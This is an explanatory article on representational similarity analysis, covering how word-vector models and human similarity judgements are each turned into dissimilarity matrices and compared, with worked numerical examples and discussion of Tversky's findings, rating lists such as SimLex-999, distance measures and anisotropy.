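# Representational similarity analysis of word vectors and human semantic judgements

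## Word vectors, human judgements and the idea of comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for comparing two systems that represent the same items, such as a brain and a computer model. A researcher works out the distance between every pair of items in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances, rather than comparing the representations of each item directly. Neuroscientists developed the method for brain recordings, and computational linguists later adopted it to study language models. When the items are words, one set of distances comes from a model that represents each word as a list of numbers. The other comes from people, who judge how similar or how closely related the words are. A high correlation means that word pairs people judge to be close also tend to be close in the model.

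### How a word becomes a list of numbers

A word vector is a list of numbers that a model learns from the way people use the word in text. The reasoning goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the set of contexts in which it appears. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis, which Lenci (2018) describes in *Distributional Models of Word Meaning* as the principle that words with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings. For example, "cat" and "dog" both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet" (Boleda, 2026, *Distributional Semantics*). If meaning shapes usage in this way, a program can recover something of a word's meaning from its usage.

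Count models do so quite literally. A program goes through a corpus (a large body of text) and counts how often each target word occurs near each of a set of context words. Lenci works through a miniature case with four targets, "bike", "car", "dog" and "lion", and nine context verbs. "Car" occurs 8 times with "drive" and 15 times with "get"; "lion" occurs 6 times with "bite" and 8 times with "get". Each row of counts is already a word vector, though a poor one, because "get" goes with everything. The usual remedy is to replace each count with a weight that is positive only where target *t* and context *c* occur together more often than chance would predict:

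$$\mathrm{PPMI}(t,c)=\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}\right)$$

After positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) weighting, the count of 15 for "car" with "get" becomes 0, while the count of 8 for "car" with "drive" becomes 1.56.

Most researchers then measure how close two word vectors *u* and *v* are by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

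The cosine of two word vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in a vector leaves it unchanged. In Lenci's example, the cosine is 0.16 for "bike" and "car", 0.17 for "dog" and "lion", and 0 for every pair of a vehicle and an animal.

A realistic table may have tens of thousands of columns, with zeros in most of its cells. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) compresses it by singular value decomposition, a way of factorising a matrix that keeps only the directions along which the counts vary most, typically 100 to 300 of them. GloVe, from 2014, reaches short vectors by fitting them to the co-occurrence counts with a weighted regression. The word2vec programs of 2013 skip the table of counts. They adjust the vectors step by step until the vector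 *a* of a word predicts well which context words *b* occur around it, by the rule

$$p(b\mid a)=\frac{\exp(b\cdot a)}{\sum_{b'}\exp(b'\cdot a)}$$

where *b·a* is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries. Words that keep the same company call for the same predictions, and so end up with similar vectors. Prediction looked like a breakthrough for a while, but in the comparisons that Lenci reviews, carefully tuned count models did about as well.

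All these models are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector. "Mouse" therefore has the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the computer device. Contextual models, such as ELMo and BERT from around 2018 and the large language models that followed, use the surrounding words to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Boleda points out that the bottom layer of a large language model is still a table of fixed vectors for words and pieces of words, which is in effect the model's lexicon.

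Two words can be close in a semantic space, the set of all a model's word vectors seen as points, because they are similar or because they are related. Similar words name things of the same kind, such as "cup" and "mug", while related words go together, such as "cup" and "coffee". Lenci judges that distributional models barely separate the two relations. In one word2vec space, the nearest neighbours of "car" include "truck" and "jeep", but also "garage", "driver" and "windshield". The nearest neighbour of "smart" is "dumb", because opposites occur in much the same sentences. The balance between similarity and relatedness depends partly on the model's settings. If the program counts only context words right beside the target, "violin" tends to be near "guitar", while a wider window tends to move it closer to "music". Anyone who collects human judgements to compare with such a model therefore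 has to decide which relation to ask about, because words like "cup" and "coffee" are closely related but not similar.

### Why the axes do not line up

A researcher can't directly compare the 300 numbers in GloVe's vector for "dog" with a person's idea of a dog, because the person has no such list of numbers. People could rate dogs for size, danger, furriness and so on, but the vector's dimensions aren't labelled with these properties. In a raw count table, each column has a clear meaning, such as how often a word occurs near "drive". Lenci observes that after compression, it is usually difficult or impossible to give a dimension a clear meaning.

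The trouble goes deeper than missing labels, as Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) show in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. LSA, word2vec and GloVe each fit two tables, *U* for the contexts and *V* for the words, and the quality of the fit depends only on their product. For any invertible matrix *C*,

$$UV=(UC^{-1})(CV)$$

so the word vectors *CV* fit the text exactly as well as *V* does, though every number in them may differ. The axes are an accident of which solution the training happened to reach. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) takes up the practical side of this, asking how to choose coordinates that would stay nearly the same when someone trains the model again.

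The training objective constrains a model's geometry, the pattern of all its pairwise distances, far more than it constrains the axes, but it does not fully determine that geometry. If *C* rotates the whole space, or stretches it by the same factor in every direction, all the cosines stay the same. If *C* stretches one axis more than another, the cosines change but the model fits the text equally well. Carrington and colleagues calculate that vectors of *d* numbers allow *d*(*d*+1)/2 − 1 independent changes of this second kind, or 45,149 for vectors of 300 numbers. They conclude that when one set of word vectors appears to beat another on tests against human judgements, the difference may owe much to an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

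### Comparing relations instead of items

Psychologists faced the problem of the missing correspondence long before word vectors existed. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the classic answer in 1970. They argued that the mental representation of a square should be more like that of a rectangle than like those of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon, but that it need not itself be square. On this view, the relations among representations should match the relations among the things they represent. Shepard called such a match a second-order isomorphism; a first-order isomorphism would be a resemblance between a thing and its own representation.

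One existing method for working with such relations was multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of dissimilarities and arranges the items as points so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* traces the method from papers published in 1938 to the work of Shepard in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal in 1964, which it describes as the breakthroughs. Researchers generally used scaling to get the map of points, because its axes might correspond to the dimensions along which people perceive things. In RSA, researchers compare the tables of dissimilarities directly, without making a map.

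In the 1990s Shimon Edelman built on Shepard's idea to develop a theory of vision in which the visual system represents the similarities among shapes and does not need to reconstruct the shapes themselves. Edelman and colleagues also applied the idea to brain scans, using computer renderings of animals and vehicles. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) recount in *Representational geometry* that both people's similarity judgements and the activity patterns in a part of the visual cortex reflected the division into categories. Researchers were also doing related work on artificial networks, and Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, credit Laakso and Cottrell with a technique of this type in 2000.

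Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the name in 2008 in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to connect measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour and computational models, three branches of neuroscience that had been hard to relate to one another. The obstacle was again correspondence, since nobody could say which unit of a model matched which voxel (one of the small blocks of tissue into which a scan divides the brain). They proposed turning each data source into a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one cell for each pair of items, and comparing the matrices. The elements of the method had a long history in psychology, as they acknowledged, but they added a common format for brains, behaviour and models, along with statistical tests. The alternative is to fit a mapping from model units to voxels, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that such mappings can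 be hard to establish and generally require a separate set of data.

This last consideration also drew researchers on word meaning to RSA. In *Of words, eyes and brains*, Anderson, Bruni and colleagues (2013) compared brain scans of nine people thinking about 51 everyday objects with word vectors built from text and from photographs. The vectors differed in length and the words were few, so a regression from vectors to voxels risked overfitting, or matching the noise in the data. RSA avoided this risk because it didn't require fitting a model. The image-based vectors correlated significantly with the brain data, and combining text and images gave the highest correlations.

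By 2019, researchers were applying the method to contextual models. Abnar and colleagues compared models including GloVe (300 numbers per word), BERT (768) and ELMo (1,024). They also compared layers within a model, and found that the first and last layers of BERT were much less similar in geometry (an RSA score of about 0.35) than the two layers of ELMo or of a similar Google model (0.75 to 0.80). A matrix can also come from a hypothesis. *Unequal Representations* (2020), which applies RSA to social bias in word vectors, compares the vectors with simple models whose geometry the researcher already understands. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) uses the same approach to follow a model's word vectors through training, and *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares five models with human choices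 of the odd word out among three.

People and models can still be compared directly when they answer in the same units. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), people and models rated the same sentences on a ten-point scale. The study correlates the ratings directly and separately uses RSA to compare how people and models organise the sentences relative to one another. Word vectors allow only the second kind of comparison.

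### The procedure in four steps

1. Choose the words. A set of *n* words yields *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, so 51 words make 1,275 pairs and 766 words make 292,995. The items need not be words, however. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) starts from ratings of 766 words on ten semantic dimensions and takes the dimensions as its items, which leaves 45 pairs.
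2. Build a dissimilarity matrix for each system. On the model's side the usual entry for words *i* and *j* is 1 − cos(*v<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>j</sub>*). On the human side it comes from ratings, odd-one-out choices or some other task.
3. Correlate the cells above the diagonal. The matrix is symmetric, so the cells below only repeat those above. The diagonal holds the distance of each word from itself, which is zero in both systems and would inflate the agreement.
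4. Test the result, commonly by shuffling the word labels of one matrix many times and counting how often chance produces a score as high.

With *D<sup>M</sup>* for the model's matrix and *D<sup>H</sup>* for the human one, the RSA score is

$$\mathrm{RSA}(M,H)=\operatorname{corr}\left(D^{M}_{ij},\,D^{H}_{ij}\right)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

where corr is the comparator, most often Pearson's correlation or Spearman's rank correlation.

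Lenci's four words are enough to illustrate the comparison. The values in the human column of this table are invented, on a scale from 0 (same) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Pair | Cosine in the model | Model dissimilarity | Human dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| bike, car | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.3 |
| dog, lion | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| bike, dog | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| bike, lion | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| car, dog | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
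| car, lion | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Pearson's correlation between the last two columns is 0.98. It is this high even though the two scales are very different and the model puts "bike" and "car" almost as far apart as "bike" and "lion", because correlation disregards differences of scale. Nearly all the agreement comes from the split between vehicles and animals. In the fourth step, this agreement proves to be weak evidence. Four labels have only 24 possible orders, and 8 of them, including the true one, keep the vehicles together and the animals together and so give a score at least as high, which means a random order would do as well one time in three.

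## Turning human judgements into a dissimilarity matrix

The example with "bike", "car", "dog" and "lion" used invented human values. To get real ones, a researcher has to ask people about the words and convert their answers into one number per pair. People can rate pairs, pick the odd word out of three, arrange words on a surface, or write down what each word brings to mind. These tasks measure somewhat different things, and some become impractical much sooner than others as the list of words grows.

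### Rating pairs

The most direct task is to show people two words and ask how similar they are. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, had 48 people rate all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, among them "bus", "elevator" and "sled", on a scale from 1 (no similarity) to 20 (maximal similarity). Averaging over people and reversing the scale turns such ratings into dissimilarities between 0 and 1:

$$D_{ij}=\frac{r_{\max}-\bar r_{ij}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

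Here $\bar r_{ij}$ is the mean rating for words *i* and *j*, and the other two terms are the ends of the scale. A mean rating of 15 on the vehicle scale gives a dissimilarity of (20 − 15)/(20 − 1), or 0.26.

Reversing the scale assumes that difference is the opposite of similarity. This is close to true for ratings. Across 21 pairs of countries, Tversky found a correlation of −0.98 between judged similarity and judged difference. But the assumption can fail when people choose between pairs. In one group, 67% of people chose West and East Germany as more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while in another group 70% chose the two Germanys as more different. Tversky proposed that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity and more to distinguishing features when they judge difference, so a pair of well-known countries, which has many of both, can be chosen in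 both tasks.

People also use rating scales differently. For *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) had 500 people rate word pairs from 0 to 6, including 20 pairs that everyone rated. On those 20 pairs, 32 people gave average ratings more than a point above or below the norm, so the researchers shifted those people's ratings by one point to compensate.

The bigger obstacle is the amount of work. Even 40 words form 780 pairs. The SimLex-999 raters took 8 to 21 minutes to rate 119 pairs, so one person would need about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours to rate all 780. A set of 751 words forms 281,625 pairs, and rating each pair once would take over 300 hours even at the fastest pace.

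### Choosing the odd word out

In the odd-one-out task, people see three words and pick the one least like the other two. They don't give numerical ratings, so differences in how people use a scale don't affect the results. Someone who picks "coffee" from "cup", "mug" and "coffee" has in effect judged "cup" and "mug" to be the most similar of the three pairs.

There are *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)/6 ways to choose three words from *n*, which makes 9,880 triplets for 40 words. Any given pair appears once with each of the other 38 words. Its dissimilarity is the share of those 38 triplets in which people separated the pair by picking one of its members:

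$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k\neq i,j}p_{ij}(k)$$

where $p_{ij}(k)$ is the proportion of people who picked *k* when they saw *i*, *j* and *k*. Suppose that each triplet has been answered once. If the third word was the odd one in 34 of the 38 triplets containing "cup" and "mug", their dissimilarity is 1 − 34/38, or 0.11. If "cup" and "lion" stayed together in only 3 of their 38, their dissimilarity is 0.92.

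The dissimilarities depend on the set of words. Each answer keeps one of three pairs together, so the average dissimilarity is always 2/3, whether the 40 words are all fruits or range from fruits to forms of government. "Apple" and "pear" would probably have a much lower dissimilarity in the mixed set. This isn't a problem when the model's matrix covers the same 40 words, but a researcher can't simply combine cells from two experiments that used different words.

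The task also leaves people to decide what "least like" means. With "cup", "coffee" and "mug", people judging by similarity would keep "cup" and "mug" together. With "cup", "coffee" and "lion", most people would presumably keep "cup" and "coffee" together, which are related but not similar. The final value for "cup" and "coffee" therefore reflects both similarity and relatedness, in proportions that depend on the other 38 words. Some triplets, such as "cup", "justice" and "lion", have no obvious answer, but people still have to give one.

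The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of words, so 751 words would require about 70 million. For large sets, researchers usually collect answers for a sample of triplets. They then fit a model that gives each word a position on several dimensions, so that the distances between words predict people's answers. The fitted distances fill the whole matrix, including cells for pairs that nobody saw. If the fitted model is spatial, however, the human matrix will satisfy the rules of geometry even where people's judgements did not.

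### Arranging words and free association

Spatial arrangement is much quicker. People drag words around a screen and put similar ones close together, so a person who places 20 words supplies 190 distances at once. But they can't show that four words are equally unrelated, because four points on a flat screen can't all be the same distance from one another. Researchers usually address this by having people arrange many overlapping subsets, then rescaling the arrangements to fit one another and averaging them. Richie, White and colleagues (2020) defended the method, stating in their paper's title that it "can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures".

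Free association tasks collect related words without asking people about similarity. According to Hill and colleagues, participants in the University of South Florida norms saw one of about 5,000 cue words and wrote down the first related word that came to mind. More than ten people responded to each cue, producing over 72,000 cue-response pairs. The proportion of people who gave a particular response to a cue measures the strength of that association.

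These strengths would make a poor matrix by themselves, because 5,000 words form about 25 million ordered pairs and nearly all of them would have a strength of zero. Researchers can instead compare the whole profile of responses to each cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people respond to "cup" with "coffee" (0.5), "tea" (0.3) and "saucer" (0.2), and to "mug" with "coffee" (0.6), "beer" (0.2) and "cup" (0.2). Only "coffee" appears in both profiles, so the cosine is

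$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.6^2+0.2^2+0.2^2}}=0.73$$

and the dissimilarity is 0.27. "Cup" and "mug" come out close even though nobody answered "cup" with "mug".

Profiles also reduce the effect of some accidental links. The norms include "gravy" and "boat", which form a compound, and "wiggle" and "giggle", which mainly share a sound. Such pairs are directly associated, but will be far apart in a matrix of profiles unless they also evoke the same other words. The matrix still reflects relatedness more than similarity. A profile has the same form as a row in Lenci's table of counts, with responses in place of context words, so a good match with a count model may partly reflect habits of phrasing that people show in both speech and association.

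It is unclear how much the choice of task alters the matrix. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025), a study of visual similarity in charts, concludes that different tasks probably constrain people differently and so lead researchers to infer different representations. But *Task-General Object Similarity Processes* compared three established tasks on the same objects and found several effects consistent across them.

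### Word-pair lists as fragments of a matrix

Much of the evidence on word vectors comes from published lists of rated word pairs. Researchers test a model on such a list by correlating the model's cosines with the human scores. This is the same calculation as RSA, apart from a change of sign, but it covers only the matrix cells that the list fills. The MEN list has 3,000 pairs drawn from 751 words, or about 1% of the 281,625 cells in the full matrix. For each list, the last column of this table gives the largest number of words whose full matrix would need no more scores than the list contains.

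| List | Pairs | What raters judged | Score | Words in a complete matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 353 | "Similarity", explained in terms of relatedness | Mean rating, 0 to 10 | 27 |
| MEN | 3,000 | Relatedness | Comparisons won, out of 50 | 77 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | Similarity as distinct from relatedness | Mean rating, given from 0 to 6 | 45 |

Raters for WordSim-353 were asked for a "similarity score", but the scale ran from 0, "totally unrelated", to 10, "VERY closely related". Hill and colleagues point out that "coffee" and "cup" consequently score higher than "car" and "train", which share wheels, windows and a function. The raters were also told to count opposites as similar. For MEN, raters judged relatedness explicitly. Each pair was compared with 50 other pairs, with one rater judging each comparison, and its score is the number of times it was judged more related.

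Hill and colleagues designed SimLex-999 to separate similarity from relatedness. Their instructions illustrated similarity with synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", and contrasted them with pairs that are only related, such as "car" and "motorway". Raters then picked the most similar of three associated pairs, for example "bread" and "toast" over "bread" and "butter", and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check of this kind. Strongly related pairs such as "movie" and "theater" therefore score low in SimLex-999 and high in the other two lists.

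A model's score can therefore change because people were asked a different question. Association and similarity overlap a good deal. Across the South Florida pairs, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between strength of association and a similarity measure based on WordNet, a database that arranges words by category. But more than 10% of these associated pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", had a similarity below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

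Pair lists also differ from complete matrices in which pairs they include. Of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999, 900 come from the association norms and only 99 are unassociated, whereas most pairs in a complete matrix for a varied vocabulary are barely related. A list like this mainly tests whether a model can grade pairs that already have some connection. RSA on a complete matrix gives much more weight to broad divisions, such as the one between vehicles and animals. SimLex-999 also has no pairs that combine a noun with a verb or adjective, because its designers thought people would find them very hard to rate. Good results on a list are therefore only indirect evidence about the geometry of a whole vocabulary.

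### Whether judgements behave like distances

Calling these numbers distances implies that they satisfy three rules, known as the metric axioms: an item's distance from itself is zero and its distance from anything else is never less than that; *d*(*a*,*b*) equals *d*(*b*,*a*); and a direct route is never longer than a detour, so *d*(*a*,*c*) ≤ *d*(*a*,*b*) + *d*(*b*,*c*). Tversky questioned whether people's similarity judgements follow any of the three. He objected to the first because people recognise some things as identical to themselves more reliably than others, but this matters little for RSA, which leaves out the diagonal. His other two objections concern the cells that RSA uses.

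#### Asymmetry

People more readily say that an ellipse is like a circle than that a circle is like an ellipse. In Tversky's experiments, 66 of 69 people preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with each pair presented in opposite orders to the two groups. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

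Tversky accounted for this with the contrast model, which treats each item as a set of features:

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and the weights *θ*, *α* and *β* depend on the task. Subtracting the similarity in the other direction leaves

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[f(B-A)-f(A-B)]$$

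If people give more weight to the features of whichever country they are asked about first (*α* > *β*), they will judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, because China has more salient features of its own. If they are asked how similar the two countries are to each other, Tversky expected them to weight both countries' features equally, which would remove the asymmetry.

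Later studies suggest that the asymmetry in ratings is small. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, found no reliable asymmetry among 84 students who rated countries and animals, or in a larger experiment with 30 varied word pairs. They found one only when the same people rated each pair in both directions, one immediately after the other, with means of 4.22 and 3.97 on a nine-point scale. Tversky had accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in others.

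Free association shows a clearer asymmetry, since "leopard" brings "tiger" to mind more often than the reverse. Part of this asymmetry may have little to do with meaning. Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (*In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, 2011) attribute some of it to a bias towards responding with common words.

In RSA the usual solution is to average the two directions:

$$D_{ij}=\tfrac12\,[d(i,j)+d(j,i)]$$

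This removes any asymmetry, however large. The odd-one-out task, spatial arrangement and the cosine between association profiles don't record direction at all. A symmetric human matrix is therefore no evidence that people's judgements are symmetric. The loss is probably slight for ratings, but an RSA score can't show whether a model captures whatever asymmetry there was.

#### The triangle inequality

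Tversky challenged the third rule with an example based on William James. In it, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Words with several senses produce the same pattern, as with "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle", which Jones and colleagues discuss.

The difficulty in testing this is that nobody observes distances directly. Suppose the three dissimilarities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. They break the rule, because 0.9 is more than 0.4. Adding 0.5 to each gives 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4, which satisfy it, and a rating scale has no natural zero to determine which version is right. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, settled the matter by assumption. They adopted a law proposed by Shepard, on which similarity falls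 off exponentially with distance, $s=e^{-d}$. The triangle inequality then becomes

$$s(a,c)\ge s(a,b)\times s(b,c)$$

They analysed ratings from 388 people on 40 triplets they had chosen as likely to break the rule. Random answers would break it 25% of the time. The rate was significantly higher than that for 4 of 19 triplets of countries and 10 of 21 triplets of other words. Jamaica, Cuba and Russia broke it for 41% of people, and "razor", "knife" and "fork" for 59%. Violations clearly occur, but hand-picked triplets can't show how common they are in an ordinary set of words. The count would also be different under a different law linking similarity to distance.

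RSA can tolerate some violations of the triangle inequality in human judgements. Adding a large enough constant to every human dissimilarity removes the violations without changing Pearson's or Spearman's correlation, so the calculation doesn't require human values that satisfy the inequality. The usual model dissimilarity, 1 minus the cosine, can also violate it. For vectors pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the dissimilarity is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair and 1 for the outer pair, which is more than the two smaller values combined.

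However, two words' cosines with a third word can limit how low their own cosine can be. If the cosine is 0.9 for "Jamaica" and "Cuba" and 0.9 for "Cuba" and "Russia", then it can't be lower than 0.62 for "Jamaica" and "Russia". A static model uses the same vector for "Cuba" in both comparisons, while people can judge the first pair by geography and the second by politics. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, found that people also violate symmetry and the triangle inequality when they judge how similar the relations in two word pairs are.

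#### The effect of the other items

Tversky also argued that the similarity of two things depends on what else is under consideration. When one group of 35 people was asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. For another group, Norway replaced Poland, and 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky explained this shift with the diagnosticity principle, which holds that people mentally sort the countries into groups and give more weight to the features that define those groups. If similarities shift like this, there is no single correct value for a cell of the dissimilarity matrix.

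A simpler explanation doesn't require anyone to change their view of any pair. Suppose half of people think Austria is more like the Nordic countries and half think it is more like its eastern neighbours. When Norway joins the options, those who favour the Nordic countries divide their votes between Sweden and Norway, so Sweden's share falls. Much of the Austrian result fits this account. In the first group, 49% chose a Nordic country, compared with 40% in the second, a difference of about three people.

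*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) separated the explanations by having people rank all the options as well as choose one. In its preregistered replications, choices shifted by an average of 4.75%, in line with Tversky's findings. In the rankings, where vote-splitting can't occur, the combined data showed no remaining effect; *Features of similarity*, in FORRT's online atlas of replications, reports a non-significant remainder of 0.41%. *Context effects in similarity judgments* (Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues, 2022) also describes the effect as difficult to replicate.

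Other effects of context may still matter. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, report reliable cycles, in which people judge a target to be more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed set of distances can reproduce such a cycle. Tversky also found that people rated neighbouring countries as more similar when the list covered two continents than when it covered one. Ratings from separate lists may therefore be on different scales, so there is reason to repeat some pairs across lists, as Hill and colleagues did.

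In the odd-one-out task, each pair of words appears with every other word in the set, so the pair's dissimilarity is an average over those third words. The matrix is therefore a fair summary of that set, but the same pair would have a different value in another set.

### What averaging over people hides

Nearly all of these methods end by averaging across people, which is sensible if people roughly agree and their differences are noise. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.67 for SimLex-999 and 0.61 for WordSim-353. Hill and colleagues obtained the SimLex-999 figure after excluding 99 of the 500 raters, many of them because their answers agreed poorly with everyone else's. Excluding people for poor agreement removes careless raters, but it would also remove someone with a consistent minority view.

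An average dissimilarity rating doesn't show whether people disagreed or shared a moderate opinion. If half of people rate "cup" and "coffee" at 0.1 because the two go together, and half rate them at 0.9 because one is a container and the other a drink, the cell will contain 0.5, the same as if everyone had answered 0.5.

Averaging can also misrepresent the geometry of people's judgements. Suppose half of people compare animals only by size and the other half only by how dangerous they are. Each person arranges the animals along a single line, but the averaged matrix combines both dimensions. A model that represents size and danger could match that matrix very well without resembling any individual's judgements.

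Evidence from images suggests that this is a practical concern. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses 192,000 choices about which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original, with each comparison answered by 40 people. The choices substantially violated a model in which everyone shares a single scale of similarity. Allowing people to have different scales removed nearly all the violations. A model that lets people differ is more flexible and therefore easier to satisfy, but the result shows that an apparently complicated rule in pooled data may come from simple rules that vary between people.

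The alternative is to build a separate matrix for each person. This is feasible with ratings or spatial arrangement if the set of words is small. It is rarely feasible with the odd-one-out task, because a complete set of triplets for 40 words would take one person nearly 14 hours at five seconds per triplet. With individual matrices, a researcher can check whether people fall into distinct groups before averaging, and can use the disagreement between people to estimate the noise ceiling, the best RSA score any model could reach.

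## Turning word vectors into a dissimilarity matrix

A static model such as word2vec supplies one vector per word. To build its dissimilarity matrix, a researcher only has to choose a formula for the distance between two vectors and decide whether to adjust the vectors first. A contextual model produces many vectors for a word such as "cup", so the researcher also has to decide which to use or how to combine them. All these choices can change which words come out as close.

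### Three distances

The usual candidates are the cosine distance, the Pearson distance and the Euclidean distance:

$$D_{\cos}=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\qquad D_{P}=1-\frac{(u-\bar u)\cdot(v-\bar v)}{\lVert u-\bar u\rVert\,\lVert v-\bar v\rVert}\qquad D_{E}=\lVert u-v\rVert$$

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, and *u* − *ū* is *u* with the average of its entries subtracted from each entry. Pearson distance is therefore cosine distance after this subtraction. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points.

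Suppose "mug" has the vector (2, 3, 1). "Cup" occurs in the same contexts but more often, and its vector, (8, 12, 4), is four times as long. "Lion" has the vector (2, 1, 3).

| Pair | Cosine distance | Pearson distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |
| mug, lion | 0.29 | 2 | 2.8 |

"Mug" is four times as far from "cup" as from "lion" by Euclidean distance, only because "cup" has a long vector. Cosine and Pearson distance ignore length, so "cup" and "mug" are identical by both measures. The two measures give different results for "mug" and "lion". All the entries are positive, which makes the vectors more similar by cosine distance. Pearson distance subtracts each vector's average first, leaving a pattern in which one vector rises exactly where the other falls. The gap between the two distances is so wide only because the example has three dimensions. The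 entries of real vectors usually average close to zero, which makes the two distances almost equal.

Vector length depends partly on word frequency, at least in word2vec. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, took 482 million words of Wikipedia and replaced each occurrence of a chosen word with one of several made-up words. The first replaced about half of the occurrences, the next a quarter, and so on, so the made-up words shared the same contexts and differed only in frequency. The more frequent ones got longer vectors. Adding occurrences in random contexts made a word's vector shorter. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) reports both effects in the names of the months. The more frequent months have longer vectors, except for "may", which is by far the most frequent but has the shortest vector because it appears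 in so many different contexts.

This is a good reason to prefer cosine, but cosine doesn't completely remove the effect of frequency. Wilson and Schakel found that a vector's direction also changes with frequency. As the made-up words standing in for "the" became rarer, their cosine with the most frequent of them fell steadily. Two words can therefore be somewhat further apart in a cosine matrix just because one is rarer.

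### Which changes leave a distance unaltered

| Change to the space | Cosine | Pearson | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all the vectors | Same | Changes | Same |
| Multiply all vectors by one positive number | Same | Same | All distances grow or shrink by that factor |
| Lengthen one word's vector | Same | Same | Changes |
| Add the same vector to every word | Changes | Usually changes | Same |
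| Stretch one axis | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The change in the second row doesn't affect an RSA score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Rotation matters more, because training leaves the axes of a semantic space arbitrary. Rotating the space doesn't change cosine or Euclidean distances, but it does change Pearson distances, because it changes the average of each vector's entries. This effect should be small when those averages are close to zero.

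All three distances can change when the dimensions of the vectors are stretched by different amounts, and Carrington and colleagues found that LSA, word2vec and GloVe leave this stretching undetermined. Dividing every vector by its length makes the squared Euclidean distance equal to 2(1 − cos). Euclidean and cosine distance then rank all pairs identically, so they give the same RSA score under Spearman's correlation.

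### Vectors that crowd in one direction

Cosine measures the angle between two vectors from the origin, the point where every entry is zero. In many models all the vectors lie to one side of the origin, which researchers call anisotropy. They usually measure it as the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which is near 0 when the vectors spread out evenly and near 1 when they point in similar directions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured 0.13 for word2vec, 0.10 for GloVe and 0.89 for the final layer of GPT-2.

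Newer models vary widely in anisotropy. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports average cosines from 0.49 to 0.997 among twelve models, measured on short neutral sentences. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six large models and finds that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest.

The simplest remedy is centring, which means subtracting the mean vector of all the words from each one:

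$$\tilde v_i=v_i-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}v_k$$

In this invented example, four word vectors share a large first entry: "cup" (10, 1, 1), "mug" (10, 5, 2), "lion" (10, −1, 0) and "dog" (10, −5, −3). Their mean is (10, 0, 0), so centring changes "cup" to (0, 1, 1) and "mug" to (0, 5, 2).

| Pair | Cosine before centring | Rank | Cosine after centring | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, lion | 0.98 | 1 | −0.71 | 3 |
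| cup, mug | 0.93 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| lion, dog | 0.90 | 3 | 0.86 | 2 |
| mug, lion | 0.83 | 4 | −0.93 | 4 |
| cup, dog | 0.79 | 5 | −0.97 | 5 |
| mug, dog | 0.52 | 6 | −0.99 | 6 |

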